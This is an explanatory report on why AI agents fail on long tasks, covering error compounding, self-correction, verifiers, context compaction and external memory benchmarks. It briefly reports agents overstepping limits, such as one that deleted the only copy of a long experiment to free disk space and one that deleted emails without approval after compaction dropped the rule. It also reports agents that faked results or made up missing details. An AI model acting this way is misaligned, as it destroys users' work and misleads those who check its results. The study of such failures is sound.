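The last column is the single-try rate raised to the power of 16. Every model does much better than that because its errors cluster on certain questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions with mixed results. Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are on questions it gets wrong every time. Its chance of at least one right answer in four attempts is 97.9%, compared with 97.8% on a single try.

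Even the stubborn errors rarely mean that the model lacks the skill. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a family of four questions, it usually did so on only one and answered the other three correctly all six times. This happened in 61% to 85% of such families, depending on the model. So an agent can be consistent on each exact task and still seem erratic to its users. The shop could work around the predictable agent because gift-card orders are easy to recognise, but it could not work around an agent that always failed on one layout of receipt if nobody knew which.

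Misread images account for about 73% of the wrong answers. The most common of these errors are misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning helps much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on questions about arithmetic and symbols, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about images.

These scores probably exaggerate how unreliable the models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of slightly older models had answered wrongly. The people who tried one question from each family got 91% right on a single try, less than the best models did. An agent could also zoom in on a picture or count letters with a short program, which the test did not allow. But an agent usually has to get many such details right in a single run.

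The results give the sceptic some support, because consistency on easy questions is improving quickly as models get better. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, single-try accuracy rose from 96.8% to 97.8%, while the strict score rose from 83.4% to 92.4%.

### After the first mistake

An error in a long run does no harm if the agent corrects it, but agents often don't. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and several Chinese models. The agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from every path that could still solve the task.

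After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake in their written reasoning. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven. The researchers call the findings on recovery and detection "directional" because they come from smaller samples. The findings also exclude about 43% of the failed runs, which went wrong gradually, without a single decisive mistake.

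Agents were about 11 to 14 times as likely to get a step wrong if they had got the previous one wrong. In software work, the error rate was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

At these rates, a string of wrong steps lasts only about two steps on average, so agents soon return to sensible steps, but those steps build on the earlier mistakes. If a customer has two orders and the refund agent opens the wrong one, it may then check the delivery date, work out the amount and make the payment without another error, and still refund the wrong item. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct.

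The most common mistakes are also a poor guide to why a run went wrong. Of the 6,967 mistakes that Rahman and colleagues classified, 45% were faulty actions, such as invalid commands or pointless repetitions, but about two thirds of those followed from an earlier mistake. Faulty reasoning and false assumptions about the available tools were much less likely to follow from an earlier mistake, and reasoning or planning errors were the first mistake in 46% of the runs that went wrong. An agent that typed fewer invalid commands might therefore fail almost as often.

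Agents fail for different reasons on longer tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way, either by inserting extra steps or by joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success held up for the first few extensions and then dropped sharply, very early on websites and later with databases. Agents rarely forgot an instruction or built on an earlier error in short tasks, but planning errors and forgetting became the most common failures in long ones.

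Both studies point to planning as an underlying cause of failures in long runs. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring because Rahman and colleagues classified every wrong step, including the symptoms, while Wang and colleagues classified whole failed runs. The evidence on forgetting is weaker because a language model assigned the causes in HORIZON, and the researchers checked its labels against a person's on only 40 runs. The sharp drop in success needs no special explanation, at least where the researchers joined tasks together, because compounding errors would cause a steep fall anyway.

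Longer tasks lower agents' scores more in some kinds of work than in others. Khanal and colleagues tested ten openly available models on tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours, giving credit for partial completion. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Perhaps a document task contains more pieces that the agent can get right separately, while a bug in one part of a program can break the rest.

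A run can also do damage and still pass. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their collection, about one for every 39 runs. None was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the test marked the run as solved. Other agents faked their results, which is closer to cheating than to error.

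### Does one mistake cause the next?

An elevenfold jump in the error rate doesn't prove that mistakes cause more mistakes, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce an even larger jump. Suppose 90% of runs are on easy tasks and contain no mistakes, while the other 10% are on hard tasks where each step has a 40% chance of being wrong, regardless of earlier steps. Across all runs, a step is wrong 2.5% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one, a sixteenfold jump even though no mistake caused another.

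Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by inserting mistakes into a deliberately dull task and observing the effects. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

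The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share were wrong, and checked its answer in turn 100. They counted the answer as correct if the model had added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting how a text will continue, and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Even the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, got worse as the researchers added errors to the history, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had none.

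Models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained them to get the right answer instead of a likely one. Another is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the prompt, which left less for them to imitate. Most leading agents now use reasoning models, so this pure form of self-conditioning is probably not a major cause of their failures.

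But the agents in the 2026 runs wrote out their thoughts at every step and still made mistakes one after another. An agent can keep making errors without imitating its earlier ones. For example, if it wrongly believes it has opened the right order, it will keep acting on that belief. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. That estimate is loose, because an agent that repeats a useless search may be copying itself or may have no better idea.

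### Catching mistakes and undoing them

The easiest way to catch an agent's mistakes is to have its environment detect them. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes in their own reasoning, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests or error messages exposed what they had missed. Agents in the terminal usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. Harder tasks may explain some of the difference, but it still suggests that a shop should focus on tools that return an error when an agent makes a mistake. For example, the payment tool could block a refund if the order doesn't belong to the customer who wrote in.

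Asking the agent to check itself works less well. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total in every turn, Google's Gemma models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Deleting old turns helped a lot, because the sum depends only on the latest total. But a refund agent that deleted old turns could lose the $20 credit the customer mentioned at the start.

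Once a mistake has been caught, the agent needs a way to undo it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's work and its surroundings, which the harness can restore. In the earlier example, a 100-step run with a 99% success rate per step had a 37% chance of success overall. If the harness saves a checkpoint every ten steps, tests the work, and lets the agent redo a failed block once, the share of successful runs rises to 91%, for about 10% more steps, provided the test catches every mistake. If the test catches only half of the failed blocks, the share is 58%, so most of the benefit depends on how reliably the test catches failures.

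Rollback can't undo a sent email or a bank transfer. It also fails if the agent can reach the saved copy, as the agent that cleared the disk could. The harness should keep its checkpoints out of the agent's reach and leave irreversible actions until the end. The refund agent can look up the order, calculate the amount and draft the reply any number of times, as long as the payment comes last and goes through only once.

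Retrying a whole task can help the erratic refund agent, but it won't help the predictable agent with gift-card orders. Retrying also requires someone to recognise the correct result. If software can compare the answers, the harness can take a majority vote. With five attempts and an 80% success rate, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if the agent is right only 30% of the time and tends to make the same mistake, voting reduces its success rate to 16%. In the running-total task, voting helped only slightly.

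A second opinion from another company's model is less independent than it seems. Kelly and colleagues found that models often fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version but rarely failed on the other three.

When answers are hard to compare, a verifier (a model or program that judges whether a step or result is correct) can choose between attempts. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small verifier with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs in which every step was labelled correct or incorrect. They trained it first on written analyses that matched the labels, and then with reinforcement learning.

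The choice of reward mattered because most steps in a run are correct. The researchers multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout recognised by the share of wrong steps that it caught, so approving every step of a failed run earns nothing. Averaging the two shares would have given that strategy a score of 50%. The researchers also added a smaller reward for a correct verdict on the whole run.

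The harness collects several runs of the same task and keeps the one that Scout rates most likely to be correct. The table compares the result with a single try by Claude Opus 4.6, and with the results when two much larger general-purpose models choose the run instead.

| | Terminal-Bench (terminal tasks) | SWE-bench (software repairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, single try | 81.8% | 75.6% |
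| Selection by Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Selection by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Selection by Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |

Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so Scout's gain of 8.4 points amounts to seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench, Scout scored only 1.2 points higher than a different agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which reached 76.8% on a single try. Scout also raised success on biological data analysis, which was not part of its training, from 50.1% to 53.2%. These gains are promising, but they require several complete runs of every task, each in its own isolated copy of the environment, so the method doesn't suit tasks such as sending payments, where every run would send a real one.

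General-purpose models are poor at finding where a run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to name the step with the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best accuracy on software runs, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 had the best on terminal runs, at 32.3%. On software runs, GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake 49% of the time. A near miss may be good enough for a programmer debugging a run, but less so for a harness that has to decide which checkpoint to restore.

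Deciding whether a run failed is easier, but the judges err in opposite directions. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failures but also about 55% of the successes. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the successes, but it also flagged only 32% of the failures. Suppose the shop used such a judge, with the same error rates, to check 1,000 refunds a day, of which 100 were wrong.

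| Judge | Refunds flagged for staff | Wrong refunds that still go out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | about 575 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 185 | 68 |

With GPT-5.5 as the judge, staff would review more than half of all refunds, and 18 customers a day would still get the wrong amount. Newer models may well be better judges. But where a fixed rule can check a refund, such as by comparing the payment with the price on the order, it will probably catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms than even a newer model.

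## How much can an agent keep track of within one task?

Suppose a customer disputes a year of charges, and the shop's refund agent goes through her orders, emails and delivery records. The agent takes 200 steps, and each adds 3,000 tokens to the prompt. By the last call the history is 597,000 tokens long, and the harness has sent 59.7 million tokens of history across all the calls. Some tests of agents already use jobs of this size. The 32 scenarios in *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) average 90 tool calls and a million tokens each.

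### What a long history costs

A language model uses earlier text through attention. Each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in the prompt. When the model produces a new token, each layer computes a third list, the query, and compares it with all the keys. It then averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys best match the query.

Without caching, the model would recompute every key and value on each call. If the provider stores them, the model computes keys and values for about 0.6 million tokens of history in the example, instead of 59.7 million. Providers still charge for cached text, but for several models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, it costs a twentieth as much as new text, according to *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026). At that price, the history costs as much as 3.6 million new tokens, a saving of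 94%. But cached text makes up 83% of the remaining cost, and a run with twice as many steps would still cost 3.7 times as much.

The stored keys and values also take up memory. If a model has 60 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each, every token needs about 0.25 megabytes, and the history of this one run needs 147 gigabytes. Many models have more compact designs, but the memory needed usually still grows with the length of the history. If the harness changes a line near the start of the prompt, the model normally can't reuse the cache after that line and has to process the rest of the prompt again.

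A longer history also contains more distractors. If one relevant token gets 1,000 times as much attention weight as each irrelevant one, it gets half of the total weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, but only about 1% among 100,000. Real models have many layers and can learn to focus more sharply than this, so researchers have to measure how much distractors hurt performance.

### How much of the window is usable

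Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 accept about a million tokens, so the disputed charges would fit, but the agent might not use all of that text well. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper, found that models made the least use of information in the middle of a long prompt. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with prompts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

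Most of an agent's work is harder than finding one sentence. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents 15 kinds of office task, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. It kept the instructions the same but increased the data from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model made 75 attempts at each size, and a program checked each final result.

| Data to read (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
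| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 96% | 72% | 64% | 79% |
| 32,000 | 84% | 60% | 40% | 61% |
| 128,000 | 34% | 39% | 21% | 11% |
| 256,000 | 15% | 21% | 17% | 7% |

The table makes length look more harmful than it is, because tasks with more data also require more work. With a constant 4% chance of failure per 8,000 tokens of data, Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed on 52% of tasks with 128,000 tokens. It succeeded on only 34%, so length itself probably also lowered its success rate. Agents explored less as their prompts grew. One agent, asked to find all the products that met certain criteria, fetched only the first 100 of more than 200, found no matches and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration level correctly as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

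These models are about a year old, and newer ones are much better at recall. Busch and colleagues tested seven newer models in coding sessions of more than 100 turns, planting facts and asking about them up to 90 turns later. Without context management, the prompts grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens, and the models still recalled nearly all the facts.

Reasoning over long text remains harder. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models on prompts of 128,000 tokens or more. The leading models did well on many of the basic tasks, but every model's scores collapsed as the tasks got harder. How much text a model can handle therefore depends on the task. A refund agent could probably find one $20 credit in 400,000 tokens but might fail to match a year of partial credits to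 the right orders in a much shorter prompt.

### Five ways to shorten the prompt

When the history approaches the limit, or earlier if the operator wants to save money, the system has to remove text from the prompt. The table shows how each common method could lose the record of the $20 credit the shop has already given the customer for her $60 kettle.

| Method | What the agent can lose | How the refund goes wrong |
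| --- | --- | --- |
| Compaction: a summary replaces the history | Anything the summary leaves out | The summary mentions a broken $60 kettle but no credit, so the agent pays $60 |
| Clearing old tool results | The full text of earlier lookups | The credit was in an account record, and the agent has no reason to open it again |
| Notes in a file | Anything the agent doesn't write down or reread | The agent notes the price and the delivery date only |
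| Retrieval: the agent searches a stored history | Anything its searches miss | The agent searches for "refund", but the record says "goodwill credit" |
| Sub-agents with their own windows | Anything missing from their reports | A sub-agent checking delivery dates sees the credit and doesn't report it |

### Compaction

Most coding agents rely on some form of compaction. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much it disrupts a run. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and stopped each run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of 12 models then compacted the history into a summary about a tenth as long, and the agent continued from there. On average, it finished only 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12, it finished 68.5%.

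The damage from compaction depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, where the findings existed only in the prompt, success fell from 53% after an early compaction to 35% after a late one. In software repair, success rose from 64% to 86%, because the files contained most of the work by the late compaction. Even without a summary, the agent finished 72% of the late-stage repairs.

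Agents more often repeated finished work when a summary left out something critical, and were more likely to stop too early when it presented a guess as settled. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a similar confusion, in which an agent can't tell a plan in the summary from an established fact. If the refund agent only suspects that a parcel got lost but the summary states it as fact, the agent may pay without checking the delivery record.

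The 56.7% figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. Each agent could take only as many further steps as the original successful run needed, so a few repeated lookups could make it fail. The histories in software repair averaged 8,800 tokens, and a harness would not normally compact anything that short.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found much less damage on longer jobs. The agents spent hours reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs or training small models. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference in scores, even though GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lower setting. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, saw its score on the research papers fall from about 0.60 to 0.38. The study used only a few tasks from each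 benchmark, so it could have missed small losses. But its results fit those of Chen and colleagues, because these agents could also recover most of what they needed from their own files.

An agent usually can't recover its rules that way. The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules against cheating. On average, about one was missing after the first summary and about two by the tenth. Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries dropped 6% of the users' requirements for what to build but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone.

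If compaction drops a rule, the agent may break it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, which is much weaker than today's best models. Extracting the user's rules separately and attaching them to the summary preserved over 90% of the rules in the paper's main tests, while ordinary compaction kept 17% on average. The shop could do the same with its refund policy and any credits it has already given.

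### Clearing, notes and search

Clearing old tool results is cheaper than compaction because no model has to write a summary. The harness replaces each old result with a placeholder and keeps the agent's own reasoning and actions. In the software repair tests of *The Complexity Trap* (2025), clearing cost the least in four of five set-ups, and its success rates were similar to those of summaries. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing improved performance by 29% on an internal search test, or by 39% when the agent could also keep notes in files. Anthropic sells both features, so independent comparisons deserve more weight.

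Zeng and colleagues ran one on the LOCA-bench tasks with 128,000 tokens of data.

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Clearing old tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Compaction | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Notes in files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Tool calls through code | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

Each figure comes from 75 attempts, so a gap of two or three points is only about two attempts. Clearing and compaction made no clear difference, while notes seem to have helped two of the three models. The most consistent gains came from keeping data out of the prompt by having the agent write a short program that calls the tools, works through all the results and returns only the answer. A refund agent could use such a program to add up every credit on a customer's account, though a bug could cause it to miss some.

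Notes are useful only if they affect what the agent does next. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes agents that have recorded a requirement or an earlier failure but no longer act on it. Reminding the agent at selected moments worked better than leaving the notes available for it to consult.

With retrieval, an agent doesn't have to decide in advance what to keep. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026), an agent saved its entire history as plain text and searched it for matching words or patterns. It scored 95% to 97% on one recall test, while methods that discard text scored at most 21%. On research sessions with several questions, it beat summaries by only 8.8 points. Yang and colleagues had trained their small model to use the search tool, which may matter a lot. Off-the-shelf models did not benefit when Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file for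 them, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse.

### Sub-agents

The main agent can also divide the job among sub-agents. If 20 sub-agents each take ten steps on the disputed charges and report back in 500 tokens, the harness sends about 2.8 million tokens of history instead of 59.7 million, and no prompt contains more than 27,000 tokens of history. This works well for jobs with independent parts, such as checking 20 separate orders, but less well for the kettle refund, because the right amount depends on the price, the delivery date and the credit together.

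Models can also be bad at delegating. In LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 34.0% of tasks in a simple harness but 26.7% in one that offered sub-agents. In some runs it started many sub-agents without the tools they needed, and later made up some of the missing details. This is only weak evidence against sub-agents in general, because the harnesses also differed in other ways and the model is a year old.

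### Choosing when to compact

A harness that compacts the context only when the window is nearly full leaves the agent working among stale text for many steps. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that compaction at fixed intervals may happen in the middle of a subtask. An alternative is to let the model decide when to compact.

Busch and colleagues compared this approach with commercial harnesses on identical coding sessions. Claude Opus 5.5 compacted three or four times per session, always after finishing an exercise or problem, and its prompts stayed below 80,000 tokens. It solved about as many tasks as it did in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and cost 34% less than Claude Code's cheapest setting. GPT-6.1 Sol compacted about eight times per session and wrote much longer summaries, so it cost 16% more than it did in Codex. One 212-turn session cost $26.29, compared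 with $12.14 in Codex. After each compaction, the model also has to process the new prompt without the cache from the point where it was cut, so frequent compaction can cost more than it saves.

The study ran only three main sessions per set-up, so it can't detect small differences in success. The saving with Opus is more certain, because each of its self-managed sessions cost less than every comparable session in Claude Code. The choice of method has a larger effect on success when context space is limited. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Cabral, 2026), GPT-6.1's score on a document research test rose from 21% to 56% when the model managed a budget of 32,000 tokens itself.

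### Lost information or poor planning?

Agents fail long tasks even when they have all the information they need. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested this with questions that required an agent to follow a chain of links through a network of facts. The researchers always supplied a part of the network that contained a path to the answer, but accuracy still fell quickly as the path got longer. The first step mattered most. An agent that chose one step at a time did as well as one that looked ahead when the researchers forced a correct first step, but every strategy failed when they forced a misleading one.

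In the HORIZON benchmark, Wang and colleagues attributed 27.5% of failures in the GPT-5 and Claude 4 models they tested to a group of causes that includes lost context, ignored context and false assumptions. Lost context alone therefore accounts for a smaller share. Context is ignored, rather than lost, when the agent disregards text that is still in its window. For example, one email agent was told never to respond to requests from outside the organisation, but it answered one after hundreds of turns.

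The inbox experiment offers a more direct test. When the researchers repeated the missing instruction just after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. The agent had made no unapproved deletions before compaction, so the summaries probably had other faults besides omitting the instruction. In one session, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

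Current coding agents probably fail more often because they plan poorly or misuse available information than because they lose information, since compaction barely changed the scores of models with large windows. Lost information probably matters much more in web research, and for rules that a user states only once. A refund dispute is closer to these cases than to coding, because a customer may mention in passing a credit that isn't recorded anywhere else.

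## Can agents remember and learn from one task to the next?

An agent loses whatever it kept track of during a run when the run ends, unless the harness saves it. A human clerk who handles the shop's refunds retains far more. After six months she knows facts, such as the rule that gift-card orders are refunded to the gift card. She remembers events, such as the $20 credit a colleague gave one customer in March. She has gained skills, and can file a damage claim with the courier in two minutes instead of twenty. She also has judgment about which complaints are probably fraudulent and which loyal customers deserve an exception.

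The agent's model starts every run with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. So in almost all current products, anything the agent learns from earlier runs has to reach it as text or files. Text can record facts and events almost completely, but only part of a skill, as written instructions or a program the agent can rerun. Judgment is the hardest to write down, because a clerk, for example, may not be able to explain what made a complaint look suspicious.

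Examples can convey some of it, though. Patel (2025), the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, describes writing essays with a language model one paragraph at a time. Its first suggestions were bad, so he rewrote them, and after a few paragraphs it began to make good ones. It lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. But his rewritten paragraphs were text, so a harness could have saved them as examples for the next essay.

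### How external memory works

An external memory is a store outside the model that the harness can write to in one run and read from in another. Using it involves five steps, and each can fail.

1. **Deciding what to write.** After a run, the model or a fixed rule picks out what to keep. A supervisor corrects the agent about gift cards, but the agent records only that it refunded order 4417.
2. **Storing.** The harness saves the material as plain text, in a database or as a network of linked facts. Lessons can take the form of programs, workflows, reflections or playbooks, according to *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026). If the agent files the gift-card rule under one customer's name, runs for other customers will never see it.
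3. **Updating and deleting.** The shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14, but the old rule stays in the store beside the new one.
4. **Retrieving.** The harness searches the store at the start of a run, or the agent searches it along the way. The agent finds the 30-day rule and misses the 14-day one.
5. **Using what it retrieved.** Even with the right rule in its prompt, the agent may ignore it or apply it to the wrong case.

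Many systems retrieve notes by similarity. They convert each note and each search into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the notes whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as that of the search. An agent that searches for "refund" can therefore find a note about a "goodwill credit". But two versions of a rule that differ only in "30 days" and "14 days" have nearly identical embeddings, so similarity can't show which is current. The memory store needs dates, or a step that removes the old rule. An outsider who can get text into the store can plant a false memory.

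### Can agents recall what they have stored?

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduces MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark of 2,071 questions about histories of 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens. The agent receives each history in pieces and sees the questions only afterwards. The questions test four abilities: finding a detail, learning a new task from examples, understanding a long text as a whole, and resolving conflicts between old and new facts. The first four rows of the table all use GPT-4o-mini.

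| Method | Retrieval | Learning during use | Long-range understanding | Conflict resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent text in the prompt | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 |
| Keyword search | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 |
| MemGPT (memory system) | 34.3 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 15.5 |
| Mem0 (memory system) | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, recent text in the prompt | 74.4 | 48.6 | 66.2 | 53.0 |

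Keyword search helped the agent find details but did not help it learn from many examples or understand a whole novel, because it returns only fragments of the text. Both memory systems did worse on every ability than putting the plain text in the prompt. To save money, Hu and colleagues gave Mem0 its text in larger blocks than they used for some of the other methods, which may have lowered its retrieval score.

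For conflict resolution, the history contains numbered facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and the instructions tell the agent that higher numbers are newer. No method got more than 28% of questions right when the answer depended on several facts. The reasoning model o4-mini got 80% right with a history of 6,000 tokens but only 14% with 32,000, so the questions are not too hard when the history is short. A refund agent has the same difficulty if it must combine the current refund window with a customer's current membership level. The tested models are well over a year old, and newer ones recall details from long prompts much better.

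BEAM extends the history to 10 million tokens. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, used language models to generate 100 long conversations between a user and an assistant, and people checked the 2,000 questions about them. The questions test ten abilities:

- extracting information
- combining facts from several places
- updating facts that have changed
- reasoning about time
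- putting events in order
- summarising
- following standing instructions
- following the user's preferences
- noticing contradictions
- declining to answer when the conversation doesn't contain the answer

With the conversation in its prompt, Llama 4 Maverick scored 24% on average at 100,000 tokens, 26% at a million and 10% at 10 million, where only the most recent part of the conversation fitted. A method that combined search, recent messages and running notes raised these scores to 36%, 34% and 27%. Spotting contradictions was by far the hardest task, and no combination of model and method scored above about 5% on it at any length. These systems would almost certainly have missed the contradiction if a customer wrote in March that her kettle never arrived and in May that it broke after a week.

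The models tested on BEAM were small or old even in 2025, but memory systems still do poorly on the benchmark's shortest conversations. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) reports scores of 34% for A-Mem and 29% for SimpleMem, two such systems.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, May 2026) comes closer to measuring what the clerk learns in six months. It uses records of agents working on a shopping site, the shop's admin pages, a forum and an office platform. Its 451 questions test what an experienced colleague would know. They cover what each page contains, how actions change it, how to carry out common tasks, which recurring problems to avoid, and which assumptions from other sites are wrong here. The memory system being tested goes through up to 500 runs, containing 115 million tokens, and passes evidence to a separate small model that answers the question.

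| Method | 100 runs (25 million tokens) | 500 runs (115 million tokens) | Time per search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity search | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 seconds |
| Similarity search with added notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2–0.3 seconds |
| Separate stores for screens, events and notes | 58.6% | 57.0% | about 26 seconds |
| Codex searching the records as files | 69.9% | 68.7% | about 3 minutes |
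| Codex with a guide, an index and search tools | 74.9% | 70.1% | about 2 minutes |

Without the records, the best model that Wu and colleagues tried answered only 14% of questions, so the knowledge did come from the records. Part of Codex's advantage may come from its model, GPT-5.4-mini, which is larger than the one the other methods used. Still, Codex, a general coding agent with a folder of old records, did better than the search systems designed for the purpose, though it was too slow for a live conversation with a customer.

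The systems did worst on questions about recurring problems, such as a form that silently discards changes. The best system overall answered fewer than half of these correctly. Finding the right record was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave Codex only the runs that contained the answer, it got 99% of the questions about page contents right, but only 52% of those about recurring problems.

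### High scores on chat tests

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory systems can score close to 100% on older tests such as LoCoMo, a set of questions about long chats. Vendors who advertise such scores have shown that their product can find a fact someone stated earlier. The chats are only about 9,000 tokens long by Hu and colleagues' count, so a current model could read the whole conversation without a memory system. LoCoMo also doesn't require an agent to act on the fact, find out whether its action worked, or do better next time.

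MemoryArena consists of 701 chains of linked tasks. In one type, an agent buys a television and in a later session has to choose a stand that fits it. An agent could correctly state the television's size and still buy a stand that is too narrow. With its whole history in the prompt, a small GPT-5 model succeeded on 16% of the chains, averaged over five types of work. The same model succeeded on 12% to 14% with each of five dedicated memory systems, and on 17% to 20% with each of four search-based systems.

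Memory did help when the history was very long. In web research, where a single stage can exceed 120,000 tokens, success rose from 6% with the full history to 24% with Mem0 and 28% with keyword search. But in physics problems, every dedicated memory system made the results worse. He and colleagues suggest this is because these systems return compressed fragments and the model was not trained to query them or use what they return.

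The low scores reflect the difficulty of the tasks as well as the limits of memory. No method completed a single group travel plan, but each plan has 30 slots with interlocking constraints, and a small model would probably have failed even with perfect recall.

### Does experience raise task success?

An agent that does better on later tasks than on earlier ones may not have learned anything, because the later tasks may be easier. To test for learning, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing an agent that keeps its experience from earlier tasks with an identical agent that starts the same task without it.

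*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents learn from one task to the next in six kinds of work, including programming, sales forecasting and querying databases. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews and scores higher the fewer exploratory searches it needs. The database has quirks, such as listing prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that notices these quirks early can save searches later, until a migration renames the tables halfway through the task.

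The researchers measure learning as

gain = (score with experience − score from a fresh start) / (maximum score − score from a fresh start)

An agent that scores 0.6 from a fresh start and 0.7 with experience, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.1/0.4, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt and no memory system, had a gain of 25.4%. When the same model kept a notepad instead, its gain was 18.2%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most, at about $63 per full run. Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, because even a perfect learner has to explore first. But Asawa and colleagues also saw agents keep incorrect early beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

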